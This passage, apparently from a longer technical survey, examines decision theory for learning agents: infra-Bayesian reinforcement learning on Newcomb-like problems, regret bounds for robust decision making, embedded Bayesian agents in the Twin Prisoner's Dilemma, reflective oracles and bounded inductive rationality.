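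Kosoy's main reply is that one-off puzzles are the wrong test. EDT and causal decision theory both start with an agent that already knows how its world works. She cares about whether a learner that repeatedly faces a Newcomblike problem ends up with the optimal reward, which value learners can fail to do. She concedes that a learner could pass this test by trying out policies one at a time, as a bandit over policies does. She thinks this misses the point because the agent should be able to exploit regularities in its world, including regularities in how others predict it.

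### Predictions that nothing can expose

Nirvana rules out a false prediction only if the agent can end up contradicting it. Consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. A perfect predictor fills the second box if and only if it expects the agent to take just that box on seeing it full. With the bandit's payoffs, the agent has four policies:

| If the box is empty | If the box is full | Actual reward | Lower expectation |
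|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 10 | 0 |
| One-box | Two-box | 0 | 0 |
| Two-box | One-box | 10 | 5 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 5 | 5 |

The third policy earns 10, but its lower expectation is 5. In the worst model, the predictor expects the agent to two-box whatever it sees and leaves the box empty. The agent sees an empty box and takes both, as predicted. The prediction was wrong about what the agent would do with a full box, but the agent never sees one, so it never contradicts the prediction and never reaches Nirvana. The agent can't distinguish the third policy from always two-boxing, which earns half as much.

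A condition called *pseudocausality* excludes such problems. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π∗ such that any policy whose possible histories are all consistent with π∗ is also optimal. In other words, a policy that differs from π∗ only in situations that never arise under that policy must do as well as π∗. In the transparent problem, always two-boxing does worse than the third policy, even though the two differ only when the box is full, which never happens under always two-boxing.

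Newcomb's original problem, Death in Damascus, the termite blackmail and counterfactual mugging are all pseudocausal. So is another transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor leaves the box empty if and only if it expects the agent to two-box on seeing it empty. The best policy there is to one-box if the box is empty and two-box if it is full, which earns 15. By committing to make a bad situation worse, the agent prevents it from arising. If the predictor wrongly expected the agent to two-box on seeing an empty box, the agent would face an empty box and one-box, showing that the prediction was wrong. In the excluded version, the agent has to give up something in a good situation to make that situation possible, and a false prediction can keep the agent from ever reaching it.

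Kosoy leans towards accepting this limit. She argues that an agent can't learn unless it discards hypotheses that its observations rule out. If it believes that the box will be empty and then finds it full, it has no reason to keep following a plan that depended on that belief. One critic replied that he expects a good learner to solve such problems anyway. But perfect predictors are rare, and a little noise is enough to make the transparent problem pseudocausal.

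### When the problem repeats

The fuzzy version comes with a theorem about repeated problems. It applies under these conditions:

- Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and there are finitely many possible observations.
- The agent's model allows any prediction at the start of each episode.
- The problem is pseudocausal.
- The agent is patient, which means that its discount factor γ approaches 1.

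Then the best lower expectation in the agent's model approaches the best reward in the actual problem. Policies that become optimal for the model as γ approaches 1 also become optimal for the actual problem.

The worst-case value under the model can't exceed the actual optimum, because the model allows for correct predictions. To show that this value can't fall far below the optimum for a patient agent, suppose the agent follows π∗ in every episode. By pseudocausality, any false prediction that would push its reward below the optimum has some chance of being exposed in that episode. Let α < 1 be the highest probability that such a prediction escapes exposure. After m episodes with such predictions, the probability that none has been exposed is at most αᵐ. Histories with an exposed prediction count as the best possible outcome, so they can't lower the minimum. Therefore, only a limited number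 of episodes can significantly reduce the worst-case value, and a patient agent loses little from them.

In the transparent problem, suppose the predictor fills the box 1% of the time even when it expects the agent to two-box on seeing it full. In a single round, the third policy and always two-boxing both have a lower expectation of 5.1. But a false prediction has only a 37% chance of going uncontradicted for 100 rounds, and a 0.7% chance for 500. Over many rounds, the third policy's lower expectation rises towards 10 per round, while that of always two-boxing stays at 5.1.

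The theorem describes the best policies for a model that the agent already has. A learner with this model among its hypotheses must converge to one-boxing in the repeated Newcomb's problem to do well under that hypothesis. But the theorem doesn't provide an algorithm that learns to do this, or show how long learning would take.

### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes. The agent needs to store only the corner points of its set of affine measures, because the minimum always lies at one of them. The update moves these corners without creating new ones. In each round, the agent computes the lower expectation of every policy on a finite list, picks the best policy and draws an action from it.

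As a check, the researchers gave the agent a single affine measure and compared its results with those of a Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandits. With the same random seeds, the two agents produced identical results, as the theory requires.

They then tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, with 1 in the transparent box and 10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor reads the probability p that the agent's policy one-boxes, and its accuracy α lies between 0.5 and 1. It fills the box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). At α = 1 this is just p, and at α = 0.5 it is one half regardless of the policy. The policy's expected reward is

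10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p)

Let p be the probability of one-boxing and α the predictor's accuracy. Raising p from 0 to 1 adds 10(2α − 1) to the expected payoff from the opaque box and loses the 1 in the transparent box, so the total expected payoff changes by 20α − 11. One-boxing is therefore best when α is above 0.55, and two-boxing is best when it is below. At exactly 0.55, every policy has an expected payoff of 5.5.

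The agent chose the best policy at every accuracy tested. Aryal and colleagues report that the approach also finds the optimal policies in Death in Damascus and the Coordination Game.

This is weak evidence for infra-Bayesianism, because the agent had nothing to learn. The researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and its beliefs did not change from round to round. With those numbers known, planning for the worst case made no difference. Any program that evaluated the formula above for each p and picked the highest value would have behaved the same way. Aryal and colleagues write that their agent one-boxes for the correct reason, while an agent following EDT does so for the wrong one. The experiment can't support that claim, because both agents would make the same choice in it. The result does show that an agent can handle a predictor if it compares policies and knows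 how the predictor responds to them.

### What caution gains and costs

The worst case does matter in the other experiments, which involve no predictor. In one of them, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities within these ranges every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, compared with 0.3 for arm 1.

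Aryal and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the expected reward of the best policy minus what the agent obtained. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret is at most 0.3 per round, which occurs when the reward probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. A Bayesian agent that settles on arm 1 can lose 0.5 per round, when the probabilities are 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.8 for arm 2. But the Bayesian agents in this comparison were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed ranges would expect 0.5 from arm 1 and 0.6 from arm 2, and would also pull arm 2.

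The "trap bandit" is more informative because the agents have something to learn. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, there are no other rewards. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is which, but Knightian uncertainty over whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents assign the risky world a probability of either 99% or 1%. All the agents in the table choose the action that currently looks best.

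| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, and no better than one with the right prior. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. With the wrong prior, this barely helped, and the catastrophe rate was still 0.645.

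In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. The reported figures fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. If so, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 means it pulled the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds, adding 0.4 to its regret each time. It learned which arm gave more reward and then avoided it, because that arm would be the trapped one in a risky world.

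The same figures show how wrong a Bayesian's prior has to be before it causes trouble. If the agent gives the risky world a probability w, the higher-reward arm is worth 0.7 − 10w and the other 0.3. An agent that knows which arm is which avoids the trap whenever w is above 4%. A Bayesian who assumed even odds would have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent, and would have lost a similar amount of reward at first in safe worlds. With Knightian uncertainty, nobody has to choose w. That is valuable if a catastrophe is much worse than a missed opportunity and nobody can estimate its probability, but a designer still has to decide that the risky world belongs in the set.

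### How fast can such an agent learn?

Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are still linear, so the agent may lose a constant amount per round forever. If a learner improves with experience, its total regret should grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret shrinks towards zero.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove bounds of this kind, using a different standard of comparison. In their framework, a model assigns to each action a set of possible distributions over outcomes. In every round, the environment can pick any member of that set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. If f(a) is the lower expectation of the reward for action a, the agent's regret over T rounds is

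T × max f(a) − the agent's expected total reward

in the worst environment consistent with the model. The agent has to match the best guarantee that the model offers, which may be less than the best action would have earned. In the bandit with intervals, the guarantee is 0.4 per round, so an agent that always pulls arm 2 has no regret by this measure, even if arm 1 would have paid 0.7. Appel and Kosoy chose this standard because an earlier result shows that, in some problems, regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

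The standard becomes more demanding when the agent has several models, because more than one can be true at once. Suppose we add the model "on every pull, arm 1 gives a reward with probability at least 0.6". If this model is true, an agent with low regret for every model must earn an average reward close to 0.6 or higher, so it has to notice arm 1's good record and act on it. The agent that Aryal and colleagues tested ignored such a record because its only model was one in which past rewards carry no information about future ones. More partial descriptions of the world could therefore make an infra-Bayesian agent less cautious without removing its guarantees.

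In each round, Appel and Kosoy's algorithm estimates a model from the data, using an estimator that imitates a prediction market. It then picks a distribution over actions that balances keeping regret low under models similar to the estimate against producing data that would distinguish the other models from it.

One of their results concerns *robust MDPs*, in which a state and an action determine a set of possible distributions for the next state. With S states, A actions and T episodes of length H, the total regret is at most of the order of

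H × √(S³AT)

apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew with T to the power of two thirds. When the number of episodes rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the new bound grows by a factor of 10 and the old one by a factor of about 22. For robust linear bandits, they also obtain a bound that grows with √T, and they reduce its dependence on the dimension Z of the model class from Z² to Z.

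The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem can achieve regret that grows with √T. The theory now gives good guarantees on how much data a learner needs in these settings, but no practical algorithm that achieves them in large problems.

A low regret bound does not by itself lead to one-boxing. If the agent's model of the Newcomb bandit allows a full or an empty box whatever the agent does, the best guaranteed payoff is 5, and a learner that always two-boxes has no regret. The best guaranteed payoff rises to 10 only if the model links the contents of the box to the agent's policy. This is easy with one state and deterministic policies, because choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action. With many states, a predictor may respond to what the agent would do in a state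 the agent hasn't reached. In a robust MDP, the possible next states depend only on the current state and action, so the bound above doesn't cover that response. The general framework can include it by treating each policy for an episode as one action, but this scales as poorly as a bandit over policies.

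## What changes when an agent predicts its own actions along with the world?

An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case over partial hypotheses instead of seeking one complete hypothesis. Another approach keeps a single prior and Bayes' rule but widens the hypotheses to include the agent itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for worlds with several learning agents, where the others' past behavior may be a poor guide to their future behavior. Opponent shaping tries to deal with this problem, but often assumes that the other agents aren't shaping anyone themselves.

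### Hypotheses that include the agent

Each hypothesis is a *universe*, a probability distribution over whole histories of actions and percepts, where a percept is an observation together with a reward. A universe therefore contains both a policy for the agent and an environment. The agent gives each universe a prior probability and then repeats four steps:

1. For each possible action, it conditions its beliefs on having taken that action and predicts what will follow.
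2. It takes the action with the highest expected return, assuming it also plans optimally afterwards.
3. It observes a percept.
4. It updates its beliefs about which universe it is in, using both the action and the percept.

Meulemans and colleagues compare this *embedded Bayesian agent* with a *decoupled* one, which has hypotheses only about its environment and updates only on percepts. A decoupled agent's action can change its predictions only through the action's effects, whereas an embedded agent also treats its action as evidence about which universe it is in, and so about the other agents there.

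If the prior treats the agent's policy and its environment as independent, the two agents behave identically. The difference comes from a link in the prior between the policy and the environment, which Meulemans and colleagues call *functional similarity*. Such a link is reasonable if several AI systems come from the same base model, or if separate agents have found the same solution to a problem.

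A link can also speed up learning. Suppose a policy has a prior probability of 1/100 for each of two players. If the players' policies are independent, the universe in which both use it has a probability of 1/10,000, which bounds the agent's total prediction error at ln 10,000, about 9.2. If the prior instead gives that universe a probability of 1/200, the bound falls to about 5.3. Universes with dissimilar agents then get less probability, so an agent in one of them may learn more slowly.

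### The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

In this problem, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

Let q be the probability a decoupled agent assigns to the other player cooperating. Cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 1 + 2q, so the agent defects whatever q is, and two such agents get 1 each. By the same reasoning, a decoupled agent in the Newcomb bandit values two-boxing 5 higher than one-boxing at every p.

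Meulemans and colleagues give the embedded agent a prior in which the other player is a copy of the agent with probability α and has a policy drawn independently from the same pool with probability 1 − α. Suppose half of the policies in the pool cooperate in the first round.

| Agent | Chance the other cooperates if the agent cooperates | Chance the other cooperates if the agent defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
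|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Embedded, α = 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Embedded, α = 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Embedded, α = 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The value of cooperating minus the value of defecting is 2α − 1, whatever share of the pool cooperates. The agent therefore cooperates in a single round exactly when it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

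The same reasoning helps in the Coordination Game, where a value learner that starts at p = 0.2 probably ends up with the worse policy. If 20% of the pool chooses a and α = 0.6, an embedded agent values a at 1.36 and b at 0.92, so it chooses a in the first round.

If the game repeats, the agent can learn that it is facing a copy. Suppose it cares only about the current round and initially assigns probability α = 0.3 to facing a copy. A tenth of the policies in the pool defect for as long as the other player does. Of the rest, half cooperate in round one, and half of those still defecting switch to cooperation in each later round. The agent and its copy both defect in round one. Because a copy always matches the agent's move and an independent policy often doesn't, the probability of a copy rises to 44%. It rises to 57% after a second round of mutual defection, and both agents cooperate from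 round three onwards.

With α = 0.05, the probability each agent assigns to the other being its copy never rises above about 34%, however long their actions keep matching. They defect forever, even though they are copies. In this example, the agents ever cooperate only if α is above 1/11.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that α is large because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents. They also prove that the Solomonoff prior, which gives shorter programs higher probability, always links policies to environments, whichever universal machine runs the programs. Neither point shows that α is large enough. A universe with two identical agents is much more probable than any single universe with two different agents, but there are far more universes with different agents, and their probabilities add up.

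### Embedded equilibria

To describe where embedded agents end up, Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*:

- each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, with its own actions counted as evidence
- each agent's beliefs give the right probabilities to everything that happens when all the agents follow their policies.

In the approximate version, the probabilities can be wrong by at most ε. The agents may still disagree about what would happen if one of them took an action it never takes.

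An *embedded equilibrium* removes that disagreement. All the agents share one distribution over the universes that could have occurred, and use it to work out what the others would do if one of them deviated from its policy. If the only such universes are "both cooperate" and "both defect", an agent that considers defecting expects 1 instead of 2, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because there each agent must assume that the other would still cooperate.

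The main convergence theorem covers games that repeat forever, in which every agent knows its own payoffs and sees all actions. Each agent's prior must have a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the universe containing all these agents. It must also give positive probability to every possible history. Then for any ε > 0, there is a time after which the agents are in an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium with probability greater than 1 − ε. If they all have the same prior, their behaviour also approaches that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

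Bell and colleagues' theorem about ratifiable policies applies only if the learner's policy converges. The theorem here doesn't assume convergence, but it doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium, since the agents with α = 0.05 satisfy it by defecting forever.

The guarantee is weaker still when agents also have to learn their rewards and can't see everything. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. An agent may believe that any change in its behaviour would be a disaster, and so never test that belief. Embedded agents may be especially prone to this, because they can treat deviating as evidence that they live in a bad universe.

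### Why agents struggle to predict each other

It is difficult to find a prior with a grain of truth. Suppose agent 1's best policy is missing from agent 2's hypotheses. Adding it changes agent 2's beliefs, which may change agent 2's best policy to one that is missing from agent 1's hypotheses. Adding that policy may change agent 1's best policy again. The process ends only when each agent's best policy is already among the other's hypotheses.

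Meulemans and colleagues call this condition notoriously hard to satisfy with large sets of hypotheses, and cite work by the game theorists John Nachbar, Dean Foster and Peyton Young. In matching pennies, for example, Ann and Ben each show heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. If both choose deterministically, they can't both predict correctly and respond optimally, because whoever is about to lose would switch. Both can do this only if they each randomise evenly. But an agent that maximises expected reward has a reason to randomise only if its options have exactly equal expected reward, and even then nothing makes it choose the mixture that the other player expects.

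Making the hypotheses as broad as possible doesn't solve this. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment but leave out worlds that contain another AIXI, and joint AIXI's hypotheses leave out its own planning.

### Reflective oracles

A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" The programs may call the same oracle, so they can query it about their own outputs.

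Suppose a program asks an oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Either fixed answer is wrong, because the program always outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction because it may answer at random when the true probability equals the threshold in the question, which here is one half. Wyeth and colleagues note that every reflective oracle has to answer this question with a fair coin toss, which makes the program output 1 exactly half the time. This resembles Death in Damascus, where a fair coin is the only ratifiable policy.

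An agent with access to the oracle can plan by querying it about programs that include other agents of the same kind. Its own policy is then a program that uses the oracle, and its hypotheses already include all such programs, so they don't need to be expanded again to cover the agent itself. In matching pennies, the oracle's random answers can produce the exact mixed strategies that make both players indifferent between heads and tails.

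*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* proves that some reflective oracle is *limit computable*, meaning that a program can compute approximations that converge to each of the oracle's answer probabilities but may never be able to tell how close they are. Reflective oracles are not computable, though they are too weak to decide whether an arbitrary program halts. If a limit-computable reflective oracle could decide this, a program could use it to work out the oracle's answer to a question about the program itself and then contradict that answer. Wyeth and colleagues extended the limit-computability result from binary outputs to larger alphabets.

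The earlier work used these oracles for decoupled agents, and Meulemans and colleagues extend it to embedded ones. They also prove that an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, exists. Its oracle answers questions about the agent's own overall predictions rather than individual programs. When a program never produces an output, a reflective oracle assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily, whereas the inductor leaves it out. However, the inductor requires all agents to have the same prior, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, though this number can grow over time.

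In both versions, all the agents must consult the same oracle, which amounts to a solution, worked out in advance, to the problem of predicting each other. Real agents from different developers would have no shared oracle, and finding a substitute is one of the problems Meulemans and colleagues leave open.

### Actions the agent is sure it won't take

As an embedded agent learns to predict its own actions, the probability it gives to actions it doesn't take falls towards zero. If the probability of an action reaches zero, the agent can't condition on that action without dividing by zero, so it can't compare it with the one it plans to take. The prior therefore has to give every history a nonzero probability.

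Meulemans and colleagues define the limit using a series of models that each give every action a positive probability, and take the values that the models' predictions approach. Different series can give different values. If the series approaches certainty that the other player defects when the agent does, defecting looks worth 1 and the agent cooperates. If it approaches certainty that the other player cooperates when the agent defects, defecting looks worth 3.

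In the Newcomb bandit, an embedded agent's choice can depend on what it thinks its action would reveal about its own policy. Suppose the agent has one-boxed for a long time. If it thinks two-boxing would show that its policy for this round was always to two-box, it concludes that the predictor would have left the box empty. Two-boxing is then worth 5, so the agent keeps one-boxing. But if it thinks two-boxing would be a one-in-a-thousand slip by a policy that nearly always one-boxes, it concludes that the box is almost certainly full. Two-boxing is then worth about 15, so the agent switches.

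The first belief is more accurate for an agent that always takes the action it ranks highest than for one that explores at random. This is awkward because Meulemans and colleagues suggest active exploration as a way to correct false beliefs about disaster.

A related problem affects agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on predictions of their own behaviour after that. The *gap* at a given point is the return from optimal planning minus the return the agent predicts for itself. The "sensibly off-policy" condition requires that, on average, the gap after the action that makes it largest is at most 1 + c times the gap after an action drawn from the agent's prediction of itself. The constant c must be below 1/γ − 1, so at γ = 0.9 the first gap can be at most about 11% larger than the second. Once the agent predicts itself accurately, this roughly means that the gap at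 each step is at most a fixed fraction of the gap at the next. Because returns are bounded, the gap must shrink to zero, so the agent ends up behaving as if it planned without limit.

Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced the condition for a decoupled agent called Self-AIXI and conjectured that the condition holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues disprove the conjecture. For any fixed planning depth, they construct a Solomonoff prior and a computable environment in which the agent never converges to its best policy, even though its prior has a grain of truth. The result depends on an unfavourable choice of the machine that measures program length. An agent that plans further ahead as time passes avoids the problem.

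### Judging decision rules by their record

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines rationality without requiring a prior that contains the truth. Its agents face a long series of decision problems, such as bets on digits of π or games against other agents, and can't work out every logical consequence of what they know. A hypothesis here is a decision rule paired with a promised reward. Roughly, a rational agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the high rewards promised.

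If the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts each action with 99% accuracy, a rule that recommends one-boxing and promises a reward of 9.9 is right on average, while a rule that recommends two-boxing is too optimistic if it promises more than 5.1. An agent that meets the criterion should therefore learn to one-box.

In the Newcomb bandit, the result seems to depend on how the agent schedules its tests. If it two-boxes by habit and tests one-boxing in a random 1% of rounds, the one-boxing rule earns only 0.1 on average, well below its promised reward of 10. If the schedule is deterministic and the predictor can read it, the box is full in every test round and the rule earns the promised 10. The agent can then learn to one-box without any theory of how its choice relates to the box.

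These agents never stop testing, so they don't depend on permanently untested beliefs about unused actions. But Oesterheld and colleagues also don't single out one outcome when such agents meet. They prove a folk theorem, a type of game theory result that allows many outcomes, typically those that give each player more than it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player can guarantee itself 1, so folk theorems usually allow mutual cooperation without ensuring it.

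### Is a choice evidence?

A causal decision theorist will object that an agent's choice has no effect on its twin, and that the agent gets 1 more by defecting whatever the twin does. An agent that cooperates because cooperating would be good news gets better evidence about its situation without improving it. The same reasoning would make an embedded agent refuse to pet the kitten if its prior linked petting to the parasite.

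Meulemans and colleagues reply that the causal approach suits an agent that stands outside the system it models, where its actions are interventions that break the system's normal pattern. An embedded agent's deliberation is one of the processes in its universe, so its actions don't intervene from outside. If the agent treats them as if they did, it ignores evidence and predicts its twin less accurately.

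The reply is convincing about prediction but doesn't settle how an agent should choose. A causal theorist can agree that agents who cooperate usually have twins who cooperate, and still deny that this is a reason to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for building their agent on evidential theory. The first is that it opens new routes to cooperation, which won't persuade anyone who thinks that defecting is rational. The second is about what is practical to build, since current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions.

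They also claim an advantage over functional decision theory, because an embedded Bayesian agent doesn't know which program it is and so doesn't have to suppose anything logically impossible. This works only while the agent is uncertain. Once it is sure it won't take an action, that action has zero probability, and the difficulty returns.

An example from Meulemans and colleagues makes the dispute harder to settle by observing behaviour. If a decoupled agent assigns enough prior probability to the hypothesis that its environment copies its actions, it learns to cooperate with its twin, as the embedded agent does. The hypothesis is false, since the agent's action doesn't cause its twin's, but nothing the agent sees contradicts it. Meulemans and colleagues consider a high prior for this hypothesis hard to justify, although "the other player does what I do" is a very short rule.

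### From ideal agents to trained models

Meulemans and colleagues think their agents resemble today's foundation models, which are neural networks that predict the next item in a sequence. That sequence can include both the model's own actions and what it observes. Such a model can predict a world that contains other predictors without simulating an endless chain of guesses about guesses, because it outputs its prediction directly.

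But developers train these models by adjusting their parameters on many separate episodes, not by exact Bayesian updating over one continuous life. A model that fits recent data can still fail when the agents around it change. Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical version to lack a grain of truth, and leave open whether its predictions would then get slightly worse or fail badly.
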